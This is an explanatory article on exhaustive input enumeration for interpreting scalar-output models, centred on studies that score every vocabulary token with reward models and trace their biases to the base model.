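# Exhaustive input enumeration: interpreting scalar-output models by scoring every input

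## What it means to score every possible input

Exhaustive input enumeration means studying a machine-learning model by running it on every input in a set and recording each result. It suits scalar-output models, which return one number for each input, such as a reward, a risk, or the value of a position in a game. If the set is small enough, a researcher can score every input, sort the inputs by score, and read the whole list. Researchers have done this with models that grade chatbot answers, toy neural networks, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, chess endgames, and models that estimate the harm from a mutation in a protein. A *sweep* is one exhaustive run, and a model's *input space* is the set of all inputs it can accept.

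Because the model outputs a single number, its scores put the inputs in order. Of any two inputs, one scores higher or they tie, and if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Scoring 256,000 inputs therefore gives the results of about 33 billion pairwise comparisons without running each one. If the model returned a paragraph for each input instead, the researcher would have 256,000 paragraphs to read and no obvious place to start.

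The same property is also a restriction. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a scalar reward can express only transitive preferences, meaning preferences without cycles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among several assumptions about human preferences that often fail in practice. Scoring every input will therefore always produce a ranking, even where the people whose judgements trained the model had no consistent one.

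### Tokens and reward models

Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, each a word or part of one, for a language model to process. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Gemma, Google's family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000. According to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), these vocabularies include words and word fragments in many languages, bits of computer code, emoji, variants of white space, and control tokens. Versions of a word that differ in capitalization or a leading space are separate tokens, so "love" appears several times.

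A reward model is a scalar-output model that scores text. Chatbot developers want answers that people prefer, but nobody can write that preference down as a formula, so the developers ask people to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They use many such choices to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

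Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual construction. Developers start from an existing language model, the base model, and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the answer into one number. The training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

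loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the reward model's score. The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other answer's.

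The predicted preference between two answers to a prompt depends only on the gap between their scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every score for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, leaves all predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a 2 on another. Training constrains the order and spacing of scores for answers to the same prompt, which is a good reason to hold the prompt fixed during a sweep.

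Lambert's textbook also covers outcome reward models, which give a probability of correctness at every token of an answer, and process reward models, which grade each step of a piece of reasoning. Generative reward models write their judgement in words; *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines them with scalar reward models. To score every possible input with any of these models, a researcher must first decide how to reduce its output to one number.

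### What a sweep needs

A sweep needs a finite set of inputs, a cheap evaluation, scores that repeat, and access to the model.

The number of possible texts of any fixed length is finite, since each position holds one token from a known list. Physical quantities such as distance and speed vary continuously, so the researcher has to divide them into steps. The sweep then scores only the points on that grid, not the values between them.

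Reward models take relatively little computation to run because each returns its score in a single pass, while a chatbot needs a pass for every token it writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts reward models' size at 350 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

A fixed network with no randomness in it can still score the same input slightly differently from one run to the next. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and graphics chips add in a different order depending on how many inputs they process together. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. They always took the most probable next token, which should have removed all chance from the output. In BF16, a common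 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied across the twelve set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In 32-bit arithmetic that variation disappeared. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was more probable by 0.01 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues studied generated text, where one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. A reward model doesn't generate text, so its errors can't compound in that way. But its score is computed with the same arithmetic, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats drift in token probabilities as a problem even when the text doesn't change. In a sweep, the drift will probably affect the ranking only locally. Tokens with nearly equal scores may swap places, but a top token with a wide lead should keep its place on any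 machine.

Coarse number formats also create ties. In one ranking that Christian and colleagues print, the scores at the bottom are all multiples of one-sixteenth, the spacing of BF16 numbers with magnitudes between 8 and 16. Six tokens share the score −9.5, so which of them is listed last means little.

The researcher must be able to submit hundreds of thousands of inputs and get back the raw number for each, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. For years, researchers couldn't get even this much access to reward models, because companies used them to train chatbots and then kept them private. Christian and colleagues noted in 2025 that no major laboratory had openly released one, and they scored every token in ten vocabularies using models that smaller developers had posted online.

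### How the cost grows, and which inputs to choose

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ different answers of n tokens, so the number of evaluations in a sweep grows exponentially with answer length. With Gemma's vocabulary, each extra token multiplies that number by 256,000. The times below assume 1,000 evaluations a second, a round figure for illustration.

| Inputs to score | Number | Time at 1,000 a second |
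|---|---|---|
| All one-token answers to a prompt | 256,000 | about 4 minutes |
| All two-token answers | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ | about 2 years |
| All three-token answers | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | about half a million years |
| All one-token substitutions in a 20-token answer | 5.1 million | about 85 minutes |
| All two-token substitutions in a 20-token answer | 1.2 × 10¹³ | about 400 years |

Faster hardware does little to increase the length of answers that can be scored exhaustively. At ten million evaluations a second, scoring every two-token answer would take under two hours, but scoring every three-token answer would still take 53 years.

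A sweep can cover every possible input when inputs are short and use few distinct symbols. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, then tested them on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) inputs. Each transformer returns 64 numbers, one for each possible answer, but marking its answer right or wrong reduces these to a single score. Gross and colleagues found this feasible for sequences of at most four numbers; a fifth would have raised the count to over a billion.

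A reward model accepts whole conversations, and there are too many possible conversations to score them all. Researchers can instead score every input in a slice, a part of the input space small enough to enumerate, such as all one-token answers to one prompt. The slice is clearly defined and fully covered, but most of its members are degenerate inputs, such as a stray bracket or half a word given as an answer, which the model would hardly ever receive in use.

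Another approach starts from a realistic input and sweeps all the small changes to it. The researcher replaces each token in turn with every other token in the vocabulary, restoring the original before moving to the next. If only one position changes at a time, the number of inputs to score grows in proportion to the length of the text. The last two rows of the table show what happens when two positions may change together. Proteins suit the method especially well because each position has only 20 possible amino acids. A chain of 400 amino acids has 7,600 single substitutions, which take about eight seconds to score at the assumed rate. Every input in such a sweep stays close to the realistic one, but the results don't show how the model scores inputs several changes away.

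### The precedent in software testing

A programmer's argument about computer arithmetic inspired exhaustive sweeps of reward models. Computers store most fractional numbers in a format called floating point. The 32-bit version, a "float", has 2³² possible bit patterns, or about 4.3 billion. Bruce Dawson, then a programmer at the games company Valve, spent some years pointing out that this is few enough to check one by one. Dawson (2012), in *In-depth*, observed that neighbouring floats have neighbouring integer codes, so a program can step through them all by counting. A computer could print every positive float and read it back in under fifteen minutes.

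The argument got its slogan from Dawson's blog post *There's Only Four Billion Floats* (2014). Dawson had found some fast rounding functions whose author had published them with assurances that they were correct. One of them, "ceil", should round a number up to the nearest whole number, but it gave wrong answers for many inputs, including one. Dawson recommended testing such functions on every float, which took about ninety seconds.

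Sweeping also gives exact counts in place of rules of thumb, such as the rule that a float holds seven decimal digits. In an article for Game Developer, Dawson tested that rule across roughly two billion positive floats and found 784,757 seven-digit numbers that a float could not uniquely identify, about 0.04% of the total. Programmers still use such sweeps. Debian's *exhaustive32_64.cpp*, a test file for a number-parsing library, loops over all 2³² bit patterns, turns each into text and checks that the text reads back as the same number.

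Like anyone enumerating text, programmers can face too many inputs to test. A function of two floats has up to 2⁶⁴ input pairs, and emmtrix's *Finding Highest ULP of Math Functions* calls testing them all prohibitively expensive for academic budgets. At Dawson's pace, it would take about twelve thousand years.

Christian and colleagues credit Dawson as a loose inspiration, and "loose" is accurate because the two exercises differ in how their results can be checked. Every input to "ceil" has a correct output, so a tester can compare the fast function with a trusted slow one and count the failures. There is no trusted table of the reward that each token deserves, so after a sweep of a reward model, somebody has to read the sorted list of scores and decide what looks wrong.

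### What a sweep guarantees

A sweep finds the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring inputs in the set it covers. In a sweep over a vocabulary, these are the optimal and pessimal tokens. It also gives the average, the spread and the share of inputs above any threshold, all exact except for hardware rounding. A sweep can also show that something is absent, for instance that no single token scores above 4.6 on a given prompt. A random sample cannot show this, because it may miss a token that scores higher.

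Conclusions drawn from scoring every input in a set hold only for that set. For one reward model, Christian and colleagues found that the best one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever scored 4.56. They then searched longer answers, using the model's gradients to propose token swaps, and found answers of two and three tokens that scored above 9. The one-token maximum was correct, but it was only about half the score of a slightly longer answer. The highest score among longer answers is still unknown, because the search tried only a fraction of them.

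A ranking also does not explain why an input scored high or low. If a fragment of code ranks near the bottom, the low score may come from human raters rejecting broken answers during training, or it may come from the base model. The training data may also have contained nothing relevant to such an input, in which case its score is a by-product of training on other text. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes what a reward model infers from comparisons as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data", and most one-token answers lie well outside that coverage. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary the base model or the preference data and score every input again.

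## Ten reward models scored on their whole vocabulary

In 2025, Christian and colleagues published the first exhaustive sweep of reward models. They chose ten models from the public leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Nine were in the top twenty that January and had between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The tenth ranked 31st, the highest of any 2-billion-parameter model. Four of the ten started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from versions of Meta's Llama 3.

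Christian and colleagues gave each model the same question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They wanted a question that calls for a short answer and has clearly good and bad ones. They entered each token in a model's vocabulary as the chatbot's entire reply, ran the model once to score it, and then sorted the tokens by score. They later repeated the sweep with "best" and with "worst" in place of "greatest". Each question took about 1.8 million runs across the ten vocabularies.

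### Two models from one developer

A developer listed as Ray2333 made three of the ten models. The paper's closest analysis is of two of them, a Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama-based one with 3 billion. The table lists the words that scored highest on the "greatest thing" question, with only the best-scoring version of each word.

| Gemma-based model | Score | Llama-based model | Score |
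|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.594 | freedom | 3.359 |
| felicity | 4.469 | LOVE | 3.250 |
| sonder | 4.219 | LIFE | 3.203 |
| Wonder | 4.188 | CONNECTION | 2.969 |
| HOPE | 4.156 | imagination | 2.844 |
| bliss | 3.922 | Opportunity | 2.641 |

The Gemma-based model's list is mostly about feelings. It includes "sonder", a word the writer John Koenig invented in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Few researchers would have thought to test such a rare word. "Discovery" and "experience" also rank high in the Llama-based model, and Christian and colleagues interpret its list as a more individualistic and active picture of what people value.

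The gap between "freedom" and "love" in the Llama-based model depends on capitalization. "LOVE" scores 0.11 below "freedom", but lower-case "love" scores 2.281, which is 1.08 below. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person would prefer "freedom" to "LOVE" 53% of the time and to "love" 75% of the time. Capitalizing the word adds almost a full point in this model and about a quarter of a point in the Gemma-based model.

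The two lists have much less in common at the bottom. In the Gemma-based model, the 22 lowest tokens that the paper prints are mostly words for murder and rape, Hitler's name, profanity and slurs, but they also include an ordinary word for Black people and, for no obvious reason, "Pathologist". In the Llama-based model, 18 of the 22 are pieces of computer code, such as ".startswith" and rows of asterisks. The lowest is ".assertFalse", a software-testing command that scores −11.438. The other four are a word for rape, "jihadists" and two ordinary words for gay people.

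Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness influenced the Gemma-based model, while training for helpfulness had more influence on the Llama-based one, since a stray piece of code is useless as an answer but does no harm. However, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, notes that the developer trained both models on the same preference data. Something other than that data must have made the lists differ, and the base model is the obvious candidate.

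### The other eight models

Two models make the contrast between love and freedom look more typical than it is. Some version of "love" ranks first in eight of the ten models, including four of the six based on Llama. "LIFE" ranks first in one of the other two Llama-based models, and "freedom" in the other, which is described above.

Ray2333's third model, a Llama-based one with 8 billion parameters, ranks "LOVE" first and the control token that marks the end of a text, which amounts to an empty reply, second. Its top twenty also includes ".Nullable", ".fromLTRB" and "InterruptedException", which are names from computer code. Code fragments rank at the bottom in Ray2333's other Llama-based model.

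The lowest tokens in the remaining models vary just as much. In one they include "opioids", "cigarettes", "Venezuela" and "Crimea". Another ranks "Democrats" and "Republicans" close to words for rape and terrorism. A third model's list is largely Persian and includes the words for "war", "skin" and "countries". Gemma-based models with 27 billion parameters put words for assault and abuse near the bottom, but one of them also has "airlines" and "semesters" there.

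Someone writing test questions would have been unlikely to find "semesters". Its low score may mean little, though, because human raters probably never judged it as an answer to such a question.

### How finely the scores can separate tokens

Ranks in these lists look more precise than they are. All 88 scores that the paper prints for the two Ray2333 models fall on a grid. The scores at the bottom are multiples of 1/16, those between 4 and 8 are multiples of 1/32, and those between 2 and 4 are multiples of 1/64. Christian and colleagues don't state which number format they used, but the pattern matches BF16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles each time their size doubles.

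The spacing probably comes from the arithmetic rather than the models. The search over longer answers used the same Gemma-based model, but the step between possible scores is eight times smaller there, as it would be in FP16, the other common 16-bit format.

Rounding affects some of the paper's own observations. Christian and colleagues point out that the Gemma-based model ranks "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the noun answers the question grammatically. The scores, 3.875 and 3.859, are neighbouring values on the grid, and a difference of 1/64 corresponds to a predicted preference of 50.4% to 49.6%. The two words are practically tied, but this still shows that the model hardly penalizes the wrong part of speech.

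The middle of the ranking is much more crowded. The Gemma-based model's scores have a mean of −5.3 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so most tokens probably score between −4 and −8. BF16 has only 128 values in that range, so on average a thousand or more tokens share each value. The order of tokens with the same score depends on how the sorting program breaks ties. A token's rank is therefore meaningful to within a few places at the top of the list, but only to within a thousand or so in the middle.

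The ranking is even less certain because benchmark results can change between runs. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that most of this variation came from the open reward models themselves, not the benchmark's code. For example, the software for one family of models had never implemented processing several inputs at once, but it gave no warning or error.

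### How far the models agree

The models' raw scores can't be compared directly. One model's average score is −30.4 and another's is 16.6 over the tokens that all ten models share. A third model's scores have a variance of less than 0.001. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the shapes of the score distributions and the rankings of the tokens.

All ten distributions have positive skew, meaning that most tokens score low and a thin tail scores far above the average. Skewness (the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation) is 0 for a symmetrical distribution. Here it ranges from 0.07, for a nearly symmetrical Gemma-based model from the company Skywork, to 1.76. Christian and colleagues argue that positive skew may suit a reward model's purpose, because chatbot training pushes towards high scores, where fine distinctions matter. A simpler reason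 to expect positive skew is that most of a vocabulary is fragments that don't answer the question, so any competent grader would give most tokens a low score.

The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of token pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.5 means that they order three pairs out of four the same way. A Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model can be compared only on the roughly 85,500 tokens that are in both vocabularies. Every pair of models had a positive tau, but the values varied widely. Two other measures of agreement gave similar results.

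Christian and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to find which models resemble each other. They tried to predict the tau for each pair of models from four facts: whether the two share a base model, whether they share a developer, how close they are in size, and how close they are on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each fact predicted tau when used alone (p < .001). With all four in one regression, leaderboard rank accounted for almost all the explanatory power (p < .0001), the base model was marginal (p < .10), and size and developer no longer mattered. A stepwise procedure, which adds and removes predictors to find the best combination, kept leaderboard rank (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), which together explained 80% of the variance.

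The researchers concluded from this that the base model influences the ranking beyond what benchmark performance explains. The regression only weakly supports that conclusion, partly because the four facts overlap heavily in this sample. The three largest models are all based on Gemma 2 and held places 2, 3 and 5, while the six Llama-based models held places 10 to 20, so a pair that is close in rank is usually also close in size and shares a base model. An ordinary regression also treats the 45 pairs as independent, even though each of the ten models appears in nine of them.

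The 80% may also be too high. A table of correlations includes each model's perfect correlation with itself, and the paper doesn't mention removing those entries. If they stayed in, they would have inflated the result, especially for leaderboard rank. On the paper's scale of closeness in rank, a model scores 1 with itself, but two different models can score at most 0.5. The 2026 follow-up reports that the base model alone accounts for 27% of the variance, and tests the base model's influence with controlled experiments.

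### Asking for the best and the worst

A high score for "love" could mean that the model rates the word as a good answer to this question, or that it gives pleasant words high scores whatever the question. Scoring the whole vocabulary again with a second question helps to distinguish these explanations.

Changing "greatest" to "best" in the question made little difference. To study the effect of "worst", Christian and colleagues used two lists of words that experts had coded for emotional tone. One sorts words into positive and negative, and the other rates them from −5 to 5. The scores depended on the question, with positive words scoring higher for "greatest" and "best" and negative words scoring higher for "worst".

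The researchers also measured how steeply the score rises or falls with emotional tone, separately for positive and negative words. The slope was steeper among positive words in eight of the ten models on the "greatest" question and in nine on the "best" question, so these models separate "good" from "wonderful" more sharply than "bad" from "horrific". The average slope on the "worst" question was steeper among negative words, but only five of the ten models showed this pattern.

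Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people. People look mainly at the attractions when asked which of two holidays they would choose, and mainly at the drawbacks when asked which they would cancel. The researchers worry that asking raters only which answer is better makes reward models less sensitive to harm. A less psychological explanation fits the data equally well. Positive words are the plausible answers to "what is the best thing", and fine distinctions among plausible answers are more useful for grading than fine distinctions among irrelevant ones.

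Many tokens score badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few score well on both, so the models don't treat "worst" as the exact opposite of "best". Adding a token's two scores helps identify those that do well on both. Evasive answers such as "subjective", "depends", "disputed" and "impossible", which fit either question, top the summed lists. "Love" is also near the top in several models, although it is an odd answer to a question about the worst thing ever. For the 8-billion-parameter model that scored code fragments highly, the list includes "recursion", "Belgium" and "Denise".

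The lowest tokens in the summed lists are code fragments and profanity, and in several models also the names of groups of people. In Ray2333's Gemma-based model, most of them are words for ethnic, national and religious groups, such as "Africans", "Asians", "Hispanics", "Germans" and "whites". In Ray2333's 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model, they include "Jews", "Muslims", "Mexicans" and words for gay people. These two models seem to penalize any mention of the groups. If a model had simply learned that a group is bad, the group's name should score badly on the "greatest thing" question but well as an answer to "what is the worst thing ever". In these models it scores badly on both. Such a penalty may be right for the "worst" question, where naming a group would be an insult, but it seems to apply whatever the question is.

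Subtracting the "worst" score from the "best" score cancels penalties of this kind. The code fragments mostly disappear from the extremes, leaving a fairly clean scale from good to bad. In most models the scale runs from happiness, joy and love down to war, abuse and cancer, though in the "Belgium" model it starts with pizza.

### What the ranking adds to a chatbot's likeliest answers

A chatbot's underlying language model also assigns a number to every token, the probability that the token comes next. Reading those probabilities takes one run instead of 256,000, so the sweep is only worth doing if it reveals something the probabilities don't. Christian and colleagues made the comparison with ten versions of Gemma, five base models and five that Google had trained further to follow instructions.

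A language model's probabilities reflect both the quality of an answer and how people usually write. "The" ranks first in most of the base models because many replies begin with it. The pair of asterisks that starts bold text is also often among the top tokens in the instruction-trained models. Gemma 2's largest instruction-trained version ranks "Sub" and "Emp" among its top eight tokens, presumably because they begin "subjective" and "empathy". A language model can finish the word in its next step, but a reward model in the sweep scores "Emp" as the whole answer.

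The difference is greater at the bottom. The language models' least likely tokens are ones that rarely start an English reply, such as fragments of Indonesian or Slovak, centuries-old French spellings, and names of programming commands. Offensive words aren't concentrated there. A token can be improbable for any reason, whereas the tokens at the bottom of a reward ranking are those the model has been trained to penalize. Adding the log probabilities for "best" and "worst" also failed to reveal either the evasive answers or the taboo words. Subtracting them worked better, and in the newer and larger versions the result began to resemble the reward models' scale from love to despair.

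The comparison was informal, and Christian and colleagues concede that a differently worded prompt might have produced probabilities closer to the reward scores. They also used Google's own chatbots rather than ones trained on any of the ten reward models, so their tables don't show how much of a reward model's ranking carries over to a chatbot trained on it.

### Common words score higher

A reward model should score an answer on its merits, which have little to do with how common a word is in English. Christian and colleagues compared the models' scores with word frequencies from a large collection of written and spoken British English. The table shows how many of the ten models scored more frequent words significantly higher (p < .05), before and after adjusting for each word's emotional tone.

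| Question | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

The adjustment matters because positive words are more common in English than negative ones. On the "best" question, a common word may score well because it is more likely to be pleasant. Once the researchers allowed for this, the effect disappeared in eight of the ten models. On the "worst" question, the bias works the other way, since pleasant words are common but poor answers. The effect persisted on that question, and the researchers describe it as more pronounced.

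Christian and colleagues call the result surprising and liken it to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have seen often. They suspect that it comes from the base model, which was originally trained to predict likely words. The evidence is good for the "worst" question, mixed for "greatest" and poor for "best". Part of the drop may come from smaller samples, because the adjustment can only use words that appear in the list of emotional ratings. The frequencies also describe English in general, not the text that Google and Meta trained on, so they test this explanation only indirectly.

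### Comparison with human rankings

To check whether the rankings match what people value, Christian and colleagues used an outside standard, EloEverything. This website shows visitors two subjects from Wikipedia, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", with pictures, and asks which they rank higher. It turns the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. By January 2025, 12,515 users had made 1,805,124 comparisons.

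The paper gives two figures for the number of subjects, 7,530 and 7,350. The first must be right, because the paper reports an average of 479.4 comparisons per subject. Each comparison involves two subjects, so 1,805,124 comparisons give that average with 7,530 subjects, but 491.2 with 7,350.

Most of the site's entries are longer than one token, so the researchers scored the entries instead of the vocabulary. They changed the question to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and ranked all the entries with each model. They repeated the comparison with two other wordings.

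The average tau between a model and the site's users was 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39, while the average between two models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, a model and the users put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models agreed on about 78%. Agreement with users was lower within the extremes. Tau was 0.19 among the 100 subjects that users ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest, where a model's order was little better than chance. Users ranked the Holocaust last, and most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

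The top-ranked input also varied between models. Five models scored "Unconditional love" highest. The other models' top-ranked inputs included "Compassion", "Imagination", "Sports bra" and "Gödel, Escher, Bach", a 1979 book about mathematics, art and music. The model that ranked "Sports bra" first also gave high scores to code fragments and "Belgium", so its rankings look unusual on two quite different sets of inputs.

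Some subjects ranked far lower in the models than on the site:

| Subject | Users' rank | Models' average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | about 202 | 6,591 |

The first two gaps are smaller than they look. Rank 320 is still in the top 5% of the list, and preferring love to gravity is not much of a fault. Christian and colleagues suggest that models trained only on text may undervalue things people know through their bodies and senses, such as breathing, which users ranked around 16th and the models ranked 321st. They may be right, but the site's users also seem unusually fond of science.

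The last row is more serious. The models put "Black people" in the bottom eighth of the list on average, while users put it in the top 3%. This fits the vocabulary sweep, where words for minority groups scored close to words for crimes. Christian and colleagues think that such words turn up disproportionately in the answers that raters reject, because people often write about these groups in hateful or unsafe contexts. A model can then learn to penalize the word itself. Earlier research found the same fault in hate-speech detectors, which flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "Muslim". Christian and colleagues use the term "linguistic erasure" for cases where a model meant to prevent harm to a group ends up discouraging any mention of it. They add that developers document their training data poorly, which makes it hard to trace a behaviour to its source.

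EloEverything is an unreliable standard for most other purposes. Its users chose to visit the site, and nobody knows how they differ from the public. They have little reason to answer carefully. They see pictures, which the models weren't given, and they are asked "which do you rank higher", a looser question than the models' "what is the greatest". "Evolution" had 3,195 comparisons while some subjects had six, so many positions in the human ranking are uncertain. The site doesn't release data on individual users, so the researchers couldn't split them into two groups and measure how well the groups agree. Without that figure, we can't tell how high a tau a perfect model of these users could reach, so 0.29 can't be read as a measure of error.

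The stronger agreement among the models also has more than one possible explanation. They may misrepresent human values in the same way, since they come from two families of base models and some have the same developers. Or they may all reflect the preferences of paid raters fairly well, while visitors to the website have different preferences. The low rank of "Black people" is harder to explain by a difference between groups of people, because only a very unusual sample of the public would place it in the bottom eighth.

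*Rejected Dialects* (2025) found a separate bias in reward models, using complete texts instead of single words. It compared their scores for texts in African American Language and matching texts in White Mainstream English. The scores matched human preferences less well on the African American Language texts, by 4 percentage points of accuracy on average, and the models often scored those texts lower than their counterparts. The models also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language. This bias is about how a person writes, not which group a text mentions, so it doesn't confirm the result of the sweep.

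Nobody outside the original group seems to have repeated the vocabulary sweep. In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten models with 54 wordings of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored words from established psychological word lists instead of the whole vocabulary. The differences between Gemma-based and Llama-based models appeared across these wordings, so they don't depend on the phrase "greatest thing ever". The low scores for identity groups haven't been tested this way, because the word lists cover values such as care, loyalty and success, not the names of groups.

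## How much of a reward model's ranking comes from its base model

In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested whether the base model causes differences like the one between "LOVE" and "freedom" in Ray2333's two small reward models. They looked for the same contrast in the base models, then trained new reward models from different bases on identical data.

### Words for agency and communion

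A contrast between two words is weak evidence, so Christian and colleagues used two categories from psychology, agency and communion. Agency is the pursuit of one's own goals, and its words include "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion concerns relationships with other people, and its words include "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary for both categories, but many of its entries are stems such as "achiev*". Completing the stems automatically produced mistakes, such as "winter" from "win*", so the researchers completed them by hand. This gave them 963 words, including 162 nouns.

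They scored the nouns as answers to 54 questions. Each question combines one of six adjectives, one of three endings ("ever", "of all time" or "in the world") and one of three requests for a one-word answer. Half the questions are about the "greatest", "best" or "most good" thing, and half are about the "worst", "most bad" or "most terrible" thing.

On the positive questions, the six Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was between 0.40 and 0.43, which the researchers call a medium effect. If both groups followed a bell curve, a random value from the higher group would exceed a random value from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot.

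Communion words outnumber agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both Gemma-based and Llama-based models, but by less in the Llama-based ones. On average, the top ten include five communion words and no agency words in a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in a Llama-based model.

A second dictionary, which sorts words by moral theme, gave less clear results. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which suggests that part of each difference has little to do with the question.

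Comparing these ten models can't establish what causes the difference. The largest are all Gemma-based, so size could explain some of it, and their developers used different data and methods.

### The same pattern before preference training

If the pattern comes from the base model, it should exist before reward model training. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the 82 dictionary nouns in both vocabularies. On the positive questions, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. It appeared in both the instruction-trained versions and the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text.

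This comparison still depends on a word list the researchers chose in advance. To find which of all the tokens best distinguish Gemma from Llama, they needed a score for every token, and they derived one from the mathematics of chatbot training.

### Turning two language models into a reward

Developers don't train a chatbot to maximize reward alone, because it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They also penalize it for moving away from the base model. For a prompt x, the training looks for a policy π, meaning a set of probabilities over answers y, that maximizes

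E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π_base) over the same answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β means a weaker penalty. The best policy is

π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To see that this is the best policy, use the formula to replace r in the objective. The objective becomes

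(1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_r)

The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π_r.

Taking the logarithm of the policy formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log( π_r(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ) + (1/β) · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Anyone who has the policies from before and after training can therefore recover the reward's ranking of the answers, provided training reached the optimum.

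Papers differ on where β goes. Christian and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by β, although their own policy formula gives 1/β. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses β for the strength of the penalty, so multiplying by β is correct under that convention. The ranking of answers is the same either way.

The formula also works for two models with no shared training history, as long as both give every token some probability. Christian and colleagues treated Gemma as the starting point and Llama as the result, and calculated the reward that would have turned one into the other. Llama wasn't trained from Gemma, so this "implicit reward" only describes how the two models differ. Calculating it takes very little compute because it needs only one run of each model. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) shows that the log-ratio for a longer answer is the sum of the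 log-ratios of its tokens.

According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, implicit reward models tend to generalize worse than ones with a separate scoring layer, even with the same data, loss function and language model. The log-ratio can show how Gemma and Llama differ, but it can't predict exactly how a reward model built on either will score a token.

### Keeping junk tokens out of the ranking

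Sorting the vocabulary by the raw log-ratio gives a useless list. Most tokens are almost impossible as answers, and tiny probabilities can differ by enormous factors. Christian and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models. With p for the probability in the first model and q for the probability in the second, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

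MWLR = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The table applies both measures to two tokens with invented probabilities.

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | Raw log-ratio | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| A stray symbol | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

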